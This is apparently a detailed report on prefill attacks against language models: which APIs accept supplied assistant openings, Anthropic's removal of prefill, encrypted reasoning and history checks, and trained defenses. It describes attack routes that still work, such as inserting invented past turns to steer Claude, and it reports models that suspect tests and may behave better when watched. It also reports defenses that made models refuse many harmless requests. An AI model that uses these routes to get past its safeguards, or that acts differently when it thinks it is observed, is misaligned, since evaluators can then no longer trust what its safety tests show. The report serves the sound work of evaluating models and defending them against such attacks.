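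The main figure for reasoning, 67.6%, may also partly reflect formatting, because the researchers had to use an imitation reasoning block in Claude's visible answer. When they let Opus 4.5 explain why it suspected an insertion there, 97% of its explanations mentioned unusual structure, especially the visible marker that opened the block. For prefilled answers, it mostly cited a voice unlike its own. The marker probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the paper's unaltered sample replies contain the same kind of block, and the model never disowned its own text. A model's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones.

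### Making the tests more reliable

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who runs an evaluation with prefills measure prefill awareness in that same evaluation and report detection and resistance separately. Because of the hidden tags, they also advise researchers to inspect the raw requests that reach the model, not just the displayed transcripts. They ask developers to track prefill awareness in new models before release, and other researchers to look for its internal causes, which behavioral tests cannot identify.

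Testers can also make the supplied text more like the model's own. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its natural replies to imitate as it wrote the opposing text, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for text supplied as reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer and from 9% to 0% for an earlier turn. Its resistance fell by less. Internal states seem to have helped the model very little here, although Lindsey's experiment had raised the possibility that they would reveal even a well-imitated insertion. The two results are compatible because Lindsey used random words that the model would almost never have chosen, while the imitations were plausible things for it to say.

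Models can recognize a test from its scenario even when its style is realistic. Souly and colleagues built a simulation of a coding assistant from records of how a real one worked. They gave models a real session and a simulated one on the same kind of ordinary task and asked which was the test. Even the best model was right only 62% of the time. All the models did better on scenarios about sabotaging safety research, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may be partly unavoidable. They add that it would matter less if models met the same tasks in real use, since they would then be suspicious there too.

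The Mythos 5 incident is a reason to treat good and bad results differently. The model described its targets as simulated when they were real people, so calling a situation simulated doesn't show that a model would behave better outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. Good behavior is less reassuring when the model does this, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well that it may not have in ordinary use.

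## Which interfaces accept a partial assistant turn?

Attacks, audits and experiments with prefills all require an interface that continues the caller's text. Whether an interface does this depends on who runs it and which model it serves. Anthropic once recommended prefills but has blocked them on every Claude model released since February 2026.

When a request ends with an assistant message, the software can continue the message, close it and have the model write a new one, or reject the request. A rejected request usually returns a 400 error, the standard web code for a request the server considers invalid. The model never receives a rejected request, so the error isn't evidence of how the model would have responded.

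Documentation shows whether Anthropic's API and two programs for self-hosting models accept prefills. For Claude models sold through Amazon and Google, useful evidence comes from Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes for a framework for building AI agents. For several other models, the only evidence is that researchers sent prefills in attack tests and received replies. The table omits Mistral, xAI and OpenRouter, but this does not mean they reject prefills.

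| Interface and model | What happens to a final assistant message | Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Continued | None; the role of the last message decides | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Anthropic API: Claude 4.6 models and later | Rejected with a 400 error | None | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude | Continued on older models, rejected from Claude 4.6 on | None | Agno, April 2026, and a developer's test |
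| Amazon Bedrock: DeepSeek-R1 | Rejected | None reported | Do, April 2026 |
| Google Cloud: Claude | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on | None | Agno, April 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Request accepted, continuation unconfirmed | None reported | Do, April 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request accepted, continuation unconfirmed | None reported | Do, April 2026 |
| DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3 | Request accepted, continuation unconfirmed | None reported | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
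| vLLM | Closed and answered afresh by default, continued on request | `continue_final_message` on, `add_generation_prompt` off | vLLM's documentation |
| Hugging Face Transformers, text-generation pipeline | Continued by default | `continue_final_message` | Hugging Face's documentation |

In the table, "continuation unconfirmed" means that the service returned a reply instead of an error. The model may have continued the supplied text, or the service may have closed the message and started a new one, as vLLM does by default. A developer can usually find out by supplying "Monday, Tuesday,". If the reply begins with "Wednesday", the model has probably continued the text. A reply that goes back to Monday or opens with an introductory sentence suggests a new turn.

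These results are also specific to the models tested. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 are no longer their makers' newest models, and a company can accept prefills on one model and reject them on the next, as Anthropic has done. With vLLM and Hugging Face's library, whoever runs the model decides whether to accept prefills, whatever its developer prefers.

### Anthropic's reversal

Anthropic was still expanding the feature in January 2025, when it began allowing developers to prefill replies in requests that used tools (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Its 2025 guide recommended prefills for controlling format and for role-play, but they did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

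In November 2025, Anthropic released a test version of structured outputs, a feature that makes a reply follow a format the developer specifies. It left testing on Anthropic's own API on January 29, 2026. One week later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, the first Claude model whose public API did not accept a prefill.

Developers gave conflicting accounts of whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days after Opus 4.6, still accepted prefills. The release notes may have added to the confusion, because they mention the removal in the entry for Opus 4.6 but not in the one for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's other documents strongly indicate that Sonnet 4.6 does not accept them. Its system card states in a footnote that partial-turn prefill is "not available for Claude 4.6 models". *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, says that such requests return a 400 error starting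 with the 4.6 models. *Model Migration Guide*, from a third-party software package, lists Sonnet 4.6 by name among the models that reject prefills.

Anthropic has kept the restriction ever since:

- **April 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation for defensive security work, rejected prefills.
- **June 2026:** Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also returned a 400 error.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the error as unchanged from Fable 5 and tells developers to use instructions in the system prompt instead.
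- **October 2026:** Anthropic warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5, in part because of prefills. Until then, the newest model in the Haiku line, Anthropic's models for fast and high-volume work, had still accepted them.
- **November 2026:** The release notes for Claude Fable 5.2 do not mention prefills, but the model falls under the general rule in *Prompting best practices*.

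Anthropic is retiring the older models that accept prefills. In 2026, it retired Claude Opus 3, Haiku 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from its own API, and it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. After that date, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 will be the only models there that ordinary customers can prefill. The old address of Anthropic's guide recommending prefills now shows a general overview of prompting, which refers readers to *Prompting best practices*.

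### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 links the change to misuse. In its list of main safety findings, the company announces that developers will no longer be able to supply incomplete responses, then calls this mechanism "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It does not explicitly say that misuse was the reason, but it gives no other explanation there.

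The system card gives no figures on how often people misused prefills. Tests by Andriushchenko's team and by Li and colleagues showed that prefill attacks on earlier Claude models were a real risk, but not how many customers used them.

*Prompting best practices* gives a different explanation. Anthropic writes there that models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". This explains why Anthropic thought developers could do without prefill, but not why it removed the feature, since a company can keep an unnecessary feature for customers who still like it. Misuse better explains why Anthropic turned a request that used to work into an error.

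A technical incompatibility may also have contributed. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5 and the Fable models, and a prefill at the start of the answer would skip the reasoning that should come before it. The 2025 restriction on extended thinking fits this explanation. But the incompatibility can't explain the original decision, because Opus 4.6 could still answer without extended thinking and its API rejected prefills even then.

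The restriction does not cover past-turn insertion. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to attacks that use it, though less so than other models, and describes the partial-turn version as the more powerful technique.

The change also complicates comparisons between Claude models. The automated auditor that Anthropic uses to test its models can still prefill Opus 4.6. Anthropic told the model scoring these conversations that behavior after a partial prefill did not represent an opportunity for real misuse and should not count toward many of the criteria. It also had the auditor use partial prefills less often, and complete earlier turns more often, on every model it tested.

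That makes sense for estimating the risk from the public API. But an improvement in misuse scores from an older model to Opus 4.6 could then come partly from the closed interface rather than the model. The scores are also weak evidence of what Opus 4.6 would do for someone with the auditor's access.

### Structured outputs

Anthropic recommends structured outputs for developers who prefilled an opening brace to get JSON. The developer supplies a schema, which specifies the fields an answer must contain and the type of each value. For the SmartHome Mini, the schema might require text values for the name, size and price, and a list of colors. Anthropic promises "guaranteed schema conformance".

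The release notes mention that the system compiles a grammar from the schema. This points to constrained decoding, the usual way to provide such a guarantee. Before each token, software works out which tokens would keep the output valid and rules out all the others. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens at position *t*, the model's probabilities become

$$P'(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\frac{P_M(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{v\in A}P_M(v\mid y_{<t})}\qquad\text{for } y_t\in A$$

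and zero for every other token. The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

The software might permit only an opening brace at the first position of the SmartHome answer. The brace would then have a probability of 1, and the result would be the same as if the developer had supplied it. But after a prefilled brace, the model can still leave out the price or add a friendly remark at the end. A schema constrains the whole answer, so structured outputs control format better than prefill, which they replaced.

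A schema does not make the content correct. If the model writes $59.99 instead of $49.99, the answer still satisfies the schema. A developer also can't use a schema to extend a half-finished paragraph, because the feature specifies the form of a new answer and does not accept existing text to continue.

Anthropic also does not offer the feature on the Fable models to organizations that manage their own encryption keys. These customers have to rely on instructions to the model and check its output themselves.

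For classification, Anthropic suggests either structured outputs or a tool with a field that accepts only the permitted labels. The tool is less reliable on several of the newest models, because their API no longer lets a developer force a tool call. The model could instead answer in ordinary text, which the list of labels doesn't restrict.

### Instructions and other substitutes

Anthropic advises developers to try a plain request for the desired format before they turn to structured outputs. It says that newer models can reliably match complex schemas when told to, "especially if implemented with retries". The mention of retries shows that an instruction sometimes fails. If it fails in a share *f* of replies and each attempt is independent, the share that still fails after *n* attempts is

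$$f^{\,n}$$

If 1% of attempts failed independently, one retry would reduce the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. In practice, the same difficult input may fail twice, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Each retry also takes time and costs money.

How well an instruction works also depends on the model. Anthropic lists JSON output among the behaviors that changed between Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 and between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. A developer who replaces a prefill with an instruction therefore needs to retest it whenever the model changes, whereas a prefilled opening brace began the answer on any model that accepted prefill.

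Anthropic recommends preventing introductory sentences with a system prompt that asks Claude to respond directly and lists phrases to avoid. If an introduction still occasionally appears, the developer's program should delete it, which is easy for a standard phrase at the start of a summary but harder when the introduction runs into the first useful sentence.

Interrupted replies are harder to handle. If a connection failed partway through an answer, a developer could once send the partial text as a prefill, and the model would continue from the last token. Anthropic now suggests quoting the end of that text in a user message and asking Claude to continue from there. Claude then starts a new turn, so it may repeat a few words, comment on the interruption or take the argument in another direction. The developer's program also has to join the two parts. If a delay does no harm, Anthropic suggests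 resending the original request instead.

Developers also used prefills to repeat reminders during long conversations, such as which character Claude was playing. Anthropic recommends putting these reminders in the user's message. In more complex systems, a tool can supply them, or the software can add them when it summarizes the earlier conversation. Some newer Claude models also accept system messages mid-conversation, and in September 2026 Anthropic began testing a kind that applies only to the current turn. Unlike a prefill, none of these methods can force the reply to start with particular words, such as the character's name.

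Anthropic acknowledges that developers also used prefills "to steer around unnecessary refusals", as when a model mistook a harmless request for a dangerous one. Prefill attacks use the same mechanism, so an interface that allows the legitimate use also allows the attack unless something else checks the content.

Anthropic says that Claude now refuses more appropriately and that a clear request should be enough. Its own tests offer some support. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often than other recent Claude models, excluding refusals caused by separate safety filters. It also reports that Sonnet 4.6 improved considerably on Sonnet 4.5 but did not match Opus 4.6. These models still refuse some harmless requests, and developers can no longer use prefill as one way of dealing with those refusals.

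### Software that broke

The developer ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that prefill had disappeared without a deprecation period, the warning companies usually give before removing a feature. This is a fair description of the new models, which never accepted prefills, but Anthropic did not change the old ones. Code that stayed on Sonnet 4.5 could keep using prefills for almost ten months after the release of Opus 4.6.

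ProAndMax published a small program for existing code that uses prefills in many places, so that they don't all have to be rewritten. It intercepts a final assistant message and turns it into a system-prompt instruction to begin with the same text. The code then works again, but the model may not follow the instruction. Some code also adds the supplied opening to Claude's continuation, as Anthropic's old API required. If the model now writes the opening itself and nothing removes it, the answer contains it twice.

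Anthropic offers a more thorough fix, an add-on for its coding assistant Claude Code that edits a project to work with a new model. The add-on replaces prefills and other outdated settings, and lists what the developer should check by hand.

The change also broke software whose developers may never have intended to use a prefill. Suppose an agent writes a progress report, stops, and later resumes before any new message has arrived. Its framework then sends a conversation that ends with an assistant message. Older Claude models tried to continue that message, but from Claude 4.6 on, the API rejects the request.

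Agno describes "silent failures or malformed requests" in conversations that ended with an assistant message. Since April 2026, its framework has added a user message to the end of such conversations when the model does not support prefills. This suits an agent that only needs a signal to continue.

Adding a user message after the partial assistant turn does not restore prefill. In the SmartHome example, the opening brace would become a complete assistant message, and the model would write a new reply after the added user message. The request succeeds, so no error alerts the developer that they have unintentionally switched from prefill to past-turn insertion.

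People who use finished products can't apply either fix, and a restriction aimed at misuse can affect them even if they have never heard of prefills. In June 2026, one user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* on a Google developer forum and estimated that more than 70% of requests to the model failed. The error message began, "This model does not support assistant message prefill." The user did not know whether Anthropic or Google had changed something. Opus 4.6 had rejected prefills since its release more than four months earlier, so a change in Antigravity's requests seems more likely than a change by Anthropic.

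### The same model from different sellers

Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of its maker, and the two don't always have the same rules on prefill. According to Do's article on Trend Micro's tests, Amazon Bedrock rejected prefills for DeepSeek-R1.

Bedrock does accept prefills for some Claude models. One developer's program sent prefills to Claude Sonnet 4.5 there, failed after a switch to a newer Claude model, and worked again when the developer switched back. Agno's update also supports this conclusion. Before adding a user message on Bedrock, it checks the version of the Claude model, which would be unnecessary if Bedrock rejected every prefill. It applies the same check to Google's Vertex AI and to LiteLLM, a program that gives many companies' models a common interface.

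Whether Claude accepts a prefill therefore depends on which Claude model is used, and the cloud companies appear to pass on Anthropic's restriction. The Antigravity error fits this pattern, since it contained Anthropic's message inside an error in Google's format. For DeepSeek-R1, the restriction must have come from the service, because anyone can download that model and prefill it, as Struppek and colleagues did. Do's result is therefore sound evidence about one model on one service at one time, but it doesn't apply to all of Bedrock, which accepted prefills for Sonnet 4.5.

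The name of the service may not identify the interface. Since April 2026, Anthropic has offered Bedrock customers an endpoint that accepts requests in the same format as its own API. Claude on Google Cloud has come in two versions since October 2026, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. A test is easier to reproduce if its report names the endpoint as well as the model and the cloud provider.

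Sellers also differ in which models they keep available. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, but the model remained on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so customers can sometimes keep using prefills with an older model after its maker stops serving it. Features that replace prefills may reach other sellers later. When Opus 4.6 was released without prefill support, structured outputs had just left testing on Anthropic's API. Customers on Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry who wanted the new model had to give up prefills while structured outputs were still in testing there.

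## How are hidden reasoning, tool calls and earlier turns protected?

An API that rejects a final assistant message still accepts assistant messages earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's API keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer's program sends the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages with each request. The program can change any of this text before sending it, including Claude's replies.

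In November 2026, Anthropic began testing message threads, an alternative in which the API keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers and the program sends only the new messages (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Anthropic says the feature makes requests smaller and faster, but doesn't mention security. Programs that don't opt in still send the whole history with every request.

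Of everything in that history, Anthropic protects Claude's reasoning most strongly.

### What a thinking block contains

When Claude reasons before it answers, the API returns a thinking block ahead of the answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes two fields in this block. One can hold a readable summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but on newer Claude models it is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. The other, the signature, holds the full reasoning, encrypted. No setting returns that reasoning as readable text.

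The developer's program stores the block and returns it with the next request. Anthropic's server uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block, then decrypts the reasoning and puts it back into the sequence the model reads. The server ignores any text the program writes into a readable field that came back empty. A caller therefore can't use these blocks to prefill Claude's thinking.

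The program also can't reorder the blocks of the latest assistant message or return only some of them. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* describes the resulting error, which developers see when their software changes a block after a tool call.

On several of the newest models, thinking blocks also carry the short notes Claude writes for the user between tool calls. Claude Opus 5 returned these notes as ordinary text, which a program could rewrite. Claude Fable 5.2 returns them as thinking blocks, and when a program sends one back, the model receives its original note.

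Anthropic was already encrypting some parts of Claude's reasoning in 2025, before preserved thinking, and decrypting them when the caller sent them back. But until September 2026, nothing tied the reasoning to the conversation around it, so a caller could change the messages before a reasoning block and send them with the block intact.

### The check on everything before the block

Preserved thinking, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, adds that tie. When a program returns a thinking block, Anthropic checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. With *S* for the system prompt, *T* for the tools and $m_1, m_2, \dots$ for the messages, a block in message *k* belongs to the history

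$$H_k=(S,\,T,\,m_1,\dots,m_{k-1})$$

The block passes only if the new request starts with the same $H_k$, byte for byte. Even a corrected typo counts as a change.

Suppose a user asks for a week of dinner ideas (message 1) and Claude suggests some (message 2). The user adds that nobody eats fish (message 3), Claude revises the plan (message 4), and the user asks for a shopping list (message 5). Both of Claude's replies began with a thinking block. If the program changes "fish" to "pork" in message 3 before it sends message 5, the block in message 4 fails because the edited message comes before it, while the block in message 2 still passes. A change to the system prompt would make both fail.

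The history $H_k$ leaves out earlier thinking blocks, which Anthropic handles separately. Each block records the one before it. A program can delete the oldest blocks to save space, but deleting one from the middle makes every later block fail.

By default, the API rejects the whole request if a block fails, and returns a 400 error with the message that the block "is bound to a different conversation". Retrying the same request produces the same error. A developer can instead have the API drop the failed block and every thinking block after it. The request then succeeds and, in the dinner example, Claude sees its revised plan without the reasoning behind it. The response lists the dropped blocks.

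The check does not cover settings such as the maximum reply length. If a message links to an image, the check covers the image, not its address, so a new link to the same image passes, but the same link fails if the image behind it has changed. Fable 5.2 is stricter in one respect, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. When an outside service supplies the tools and its tool list changes between requests, blocks from Fable 5.2 can fail where those from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would pass.

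Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, but only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read blocks either of them produces. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error but keeps the messages and tool calls.

Some models' blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, such as another account in the same parent organization. In any other account, the API drops them, again without an error. Anthropic's customer help page *Preserved thinking* gives two reasons for this rule. It keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information in the encrypted reasoning, and it makes it harder for someone with a banned account to continue the same transcripts in a new one.

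### Models and accounts covered

The table shows where each restriction applied at the start of December 2026. "New accounts" are those created at or after 00:00 UTC on August 31, 2026.

| Model | History check, new accounts | History check, older accounts | Blocks tied to an account | Forced tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced | Yes | Rejected |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced | Yes | Rejected |
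| Claude Fable 5.1 | Enforced | Not enforced | No | Rejected |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced | No | Rejected |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced | Yes | Rejected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | Not enforced | Yes | Accepted |

The same date applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When a program on an older account edits the conversation history on Fable 5.1, the API records the mismatch but still passes the reasoning block to the model, unless the program requests enforcement. So on four of these six models, the owner of an older account can still change the conversation around Claude's reasoning.

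Anthropic says it began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The cut-off works well against someone who opens accounts in bulk, since nobody can backdate an account. It doesn't prevent owners from misusing older accounts, a gap Anthropic closed only on the 5.2 models.

The table omits Claude Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic's documents conflict on whether it runs the history check. In September, *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* stated that it did not. By late November, Anthropic listed it among the models with preserved thinking, but the December help page leaves it out. The guide to Mythos 5.2 describes the error as a change from Mythos 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock specifically, so Anthropic may have extended the check to Mythos 5.1 on other services in the meantime.

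### Distillation as the motive

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's terms prohibit doing this without permission, and the company calls it illicit distillation. Written reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it includes the steps that lead to an answer. According to Anthropic, illicit distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts, and the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

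Encryption alone could not protect the reasoning, because the model has to read it decrypted to continue from it. Anthropic reports that altering earlier turns was a common and publicly documented technique in distillation campaigns, and that edited histories could expose reasoning the encryption was meant to hide. In its launch documentation, Anthropic gave a broader reason for the check that includes distillation. It wrote that nobody should be able to take reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replay it under another, "potentially adversarial" set.

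Anthropic gives no figures for how much distillation the check prevents. The check can't prevent all distillation, since anyone who pays for Claude's answers can still collect them and train on them.

A caller can also ask Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer. Several recent models may refuse, and the API labels these refusals "reasoning extraction". Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a refusal that comes before any output, but since September 24, 2026, it has charged for this kind and two others, saying it measures few false positives among them. Developers can have Anthropic automatically send a refused request to another model, but not if it was refused as reasoning extraction.

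### Forced tool calls

Anthropic implements a required tool call as a prefill, so a caller who requires one fixes the start of the assistant turn without writing it. Some models still accepted this indirect prefill for months after Anthropic stopped accepting prefills from callers. That changed with Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Opus 5.5 on September 22. Both return a 400 error if a caller requires a call to a particular tool or to at least one tool in the list.

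Anthropic says Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 don't accept forced tool calls because reasoning is always on and a forced call would skip it. The model would then reason inside the tool's inputs, which makes them worse. In the release notes for Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that the restriction is the same as on Fable 5.1. Reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5 too, so the same explanation probably applies. But Fable 5 also had always-on reasoning and accepted forced tool use, so the two were technically compatible. Anthropic does not mention misuse as a reason in either case.

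Anthropic uses Haiku 5.5 in a tutorial on forced tool use because that model still supports it. For the other models, Anthropic recommends letting the model choose, naming the tool in the instructions and turning on strict mode, which makes the inputs of any call match the developer's schema.

In one sample request in the migration guide for Fable 5.1, an electronics shop's customer asks whether they can still return headphones after opening the box. The shop wants Claude to search its help center before answering, so the program adds a system message with that instruction after the customer's question. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions reliably but gives no success rate, and strict mode doesn't help if Claude misses the instruction.

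### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also return reasoning that callers can send back but not read. When OpenAI's Responses API stores a conversation on OpenAI's servers, the program doesn't have to handle the reasoning. If developers turn storage off, the program can request encrypted reasoning items, save them and send them back with later messages, according to OpenAI's 2025 documentation. OpenAI presented these items mainly as a way to preserve a model's reasoning between requests for customers who don't let OpenAI retain their data.

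Google calls its version thought signatures. Its documentation describes them as encrypted representations of a Gemini model's reasoning, which the program should return exactly as it received them. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google required signatures with tool calls and returned an error if one was missing, but only recommended them with ordinary text. It also documented a placeholder signature for tool calls the model had not made, such as those in a conversation moved from another model, so developers could still give Gemini a history containing such calls.

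In that documentation, both companies focused mainly on keeping reasoning available across requests. Neither described a comparison of the whole preceding conversation like the one Anthropic introduced in 2026, but either may have added one since or run one without documenting it.

### What a caller can still write

Anthropic's history check applies only when a request contains a thinking block. The electronics shop's request has none, so Fable 5.1 accepts its earlier assistant message, which thanks the customer and asks how it can help with the order, as part of the history. Anthropic wrote this message for the example, and a caller can write any other complete assistant message in the same way. Past-turn insertion therefore remains possible on all the models in the table.

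A caller can also start from a real conversation, remove all the thinking blocks, and rewrite the remaining messages and tool calls. Anthropic suggests removing all the blocks as one way to recover from a failed check. A caller who wants to keep Claude's reasoning can leave the existing history unchanged and add invented messages after the last thinking block, because the check covers only what came before that block.

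Preserved thinking protects Claude's reasoning from the caller but does little against other text the caller writes. Anthropic had acknowledged that inserting past turns still worked to some extent against Opus 4.6, and the new check does not address this. Claude might recognize an invented message more easily if it lacks reasoning and Claude's other replies include it. That would be a weak clue, since Claude sometimes answers simple requests without reasoning.

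Some safety research is still possible through the public API because testers can write misconduct into a Claude model's earlier turns. But experiments that edit a model's actual reasoning require an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

### The cost to honest software

Many ordinary programs edit their conversation histories. Some put the current time in the system prompt, which changes the start of the conversation with every request and makes every existing thinking block fail. Others add a reminder to the latest message and delete it on the next request so that reminders don't pile up. Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, already keep the history intact, but developers who assemble the messages themselves may have to change their code. Anthropic offers a replacement for each common edit that leaves earlier text unchanged.

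| Edit to the history | Replacement |
|---|---|
| New system prompt with each request | A system message at the point where something changes |
| Reminder that the program later deletes | A system message for one turn, which stays in the history but which the model no longer sees |
| Tools added or removed partway through | A full list at the start, then messages that offer or withdraw individual tools |
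| Link to a file whose contents change | A single upload that later messages refer to |
| Old messages deleted or summarized | Deletion or summarizing on Anthropic's servers |

Summarizing is the hardest to replace. Many programs summarize only the older messages of a long conversation and keep the recent ones word for word. The recent thinking blocks then fail because Claude produced them after the full messages, and they now follow a summary. Anthropic considers this the most likely reason developers will need to change their code.

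The simplest solution is to summarize the whole conversation and start again from the summary, with no thinking blocks. Anthropic says this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work, but Claude loses the exact wording of recent messages. Since September 14, 2026, a program can instead request a signed summary from the API to replace the older messages. The program can keep recent messages in full after the summary, and their reasoning can remain valid.

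Developers can also let the API drop the blocks that fail. Anthropic advises this only as a stopgap, because Claude may then produce many more output tokens, which the developer pays for.

Anthropic warns that the cut-off date can hide errors from developers whose tools run on other people's accounts. The developer probably has an older account, where Fable 5.1 accepts edits, while new customers get errors. The developer can catch the problem by turning on the check for test requests, which works from any account.

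Keeping the history unchanged also saves money. The API can store a processed conversation and reuse it as long as the beginning of the conversation stays the same. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, but $0.20 per million tokens read from this store, so a history of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents instead of 80. A program that rewrote its system prompt with every request was already losing most of that saving before Anthropic introduced the check.

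## What protects a model whose interface accepts a supplied opening?

When a hosted service or self-hosted model accepts partial assistant turns, protection has to come from the model's training, software that corrects the model as it runs, or a check on its output. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on models with at most 27 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first.

### Training a model to turn back

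In the invented example, a model that had started to agree turned back to a refusal 70% of the time. In the 2024 paper that introduced shallow safety alignment, Qi and colleagues proposed training this ability directly. Their safety recovery examples consist of a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. With *r* for the refusal, *x* for the request and its markers, and $y_{\le k}$ for the opening, training reduces

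$$-\sum_{t}\log P_M(r_t\mid x,\,y_{\le k},\,r_{<t})$$

This quantity is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability even after a harmful opening. Ordinary safety training leaves out the harmful opening, $y_{\le k}$.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, included models trained on recovery examples in a comparison of defenses. They give no prefill results for these models, but they show that the training can make a model answer fewer harmless requests and reduce its general ability. On 50 harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous, the share that Llama3-8B answered fell from 98% to 26% after the training, and the share that Gemma2-2B answered fell from 98% to 40%. Gemma2-2B's average score on six tests of general ability also fell, from 61.2% to 45.5%. Qwen2.5-14B lost about four points of ability but answered slightly more of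 the harmless requests than before, so the effects vary a good deal between models.

*INSEP*, by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), uses recovery examples in a defense meant mainly to stop people from editing refusals out of a model's weights. At each training step, the software picks new agreeing openings from a pool and trains the model to follow them with the refusals it originally gave without an opening. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original answers to harmless requests.

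On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP lowered the average harm score after an agreeing opening from 0.101 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed. Training on harmless answers may be why INSEP avoided the large rise in refusals that Coalson and Hong saw, although the two studies used different models and judges.

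However, the attack in this test was weak, since even the undefended model had a low score. Its openings only expressed agreement to help, and Struppek and colleagues found that general agreement worked much less often than openings that named the subject or imitated a system message. INSEP also trains the model on openings of this kind, so the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to an unfamiliar kind.

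Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used a wider range of openings. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered input as it would to the original. For prefills, the original input is the harmful request alone, and the software records the probabilities $p$ that the untrained model gives for the first token of its reply. It then adds an opening of *k* tokens and trains the model to give the same probabilities at every position along it. With $q_j$ for the model's probabilities at position *j* and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, training reduces

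$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,\,q_j)$$

If the untrained model would almost always begin with "I cannot", the trained model becomes likely to write "I cannot" at any point in the opening, even mid-sentence. A smaller part of the training uses ordinary refusals to keep the model from drifting toward compliance.

Gautam and colleagues also tried three versions of consistency training that compare the model's internal states instead of its output probabilities. These work against some attacks that change the user's message, but on their own they did almost nothing against prefills. Each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so the internal states for the request are identical whether or not an opening follows, and there is no difference for the training to correct.

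Gautam and colleagues tested the models on the ClearHarm requests, using openings that followed the 23 strategies from the study of 50 models. They subtracted the compliance rate without an opening from the rate with one. For Gemma-3-27B, the difference was 52 percentage points before training and zero after training on output probabilities. It was also zero for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training.

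This is the best result for any of the trained defenses, but it comes from only 50 attacks. If an attack worked 3% of the time, 50 independent attempts would all fail in about one test out of five. The training openings also followed the same strategies as the test openings. Gautam and colleagues report almost no change in general ability on two benchmarks, but their main results do not include how often the model refuses harmless requests.

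Training against other problems gave Gemma-3-27B partial protection. The increase in compliance from a supplied opening fell from 52 points to 34 after either consistency training against attacks in the user's message or training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. Training the model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers reduced the increase to 40 points, but raised the success rate of attacks in the user's message from 49% to 87%. Part of the drop to 40 may come from the measure, which subtracts compliance without an opening, so a model that already complies more readily has less room for an increase.

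None of these tests included an attacker who studied the trained model and wrote new openings for it. That is a serious gap, because a tailored opening worked much better on GPT-OSS-120B than generic ones did. The recovery-trained models that Zhang and colleagues tested also still failed against a long enough prefill.

### Making refusal redundant

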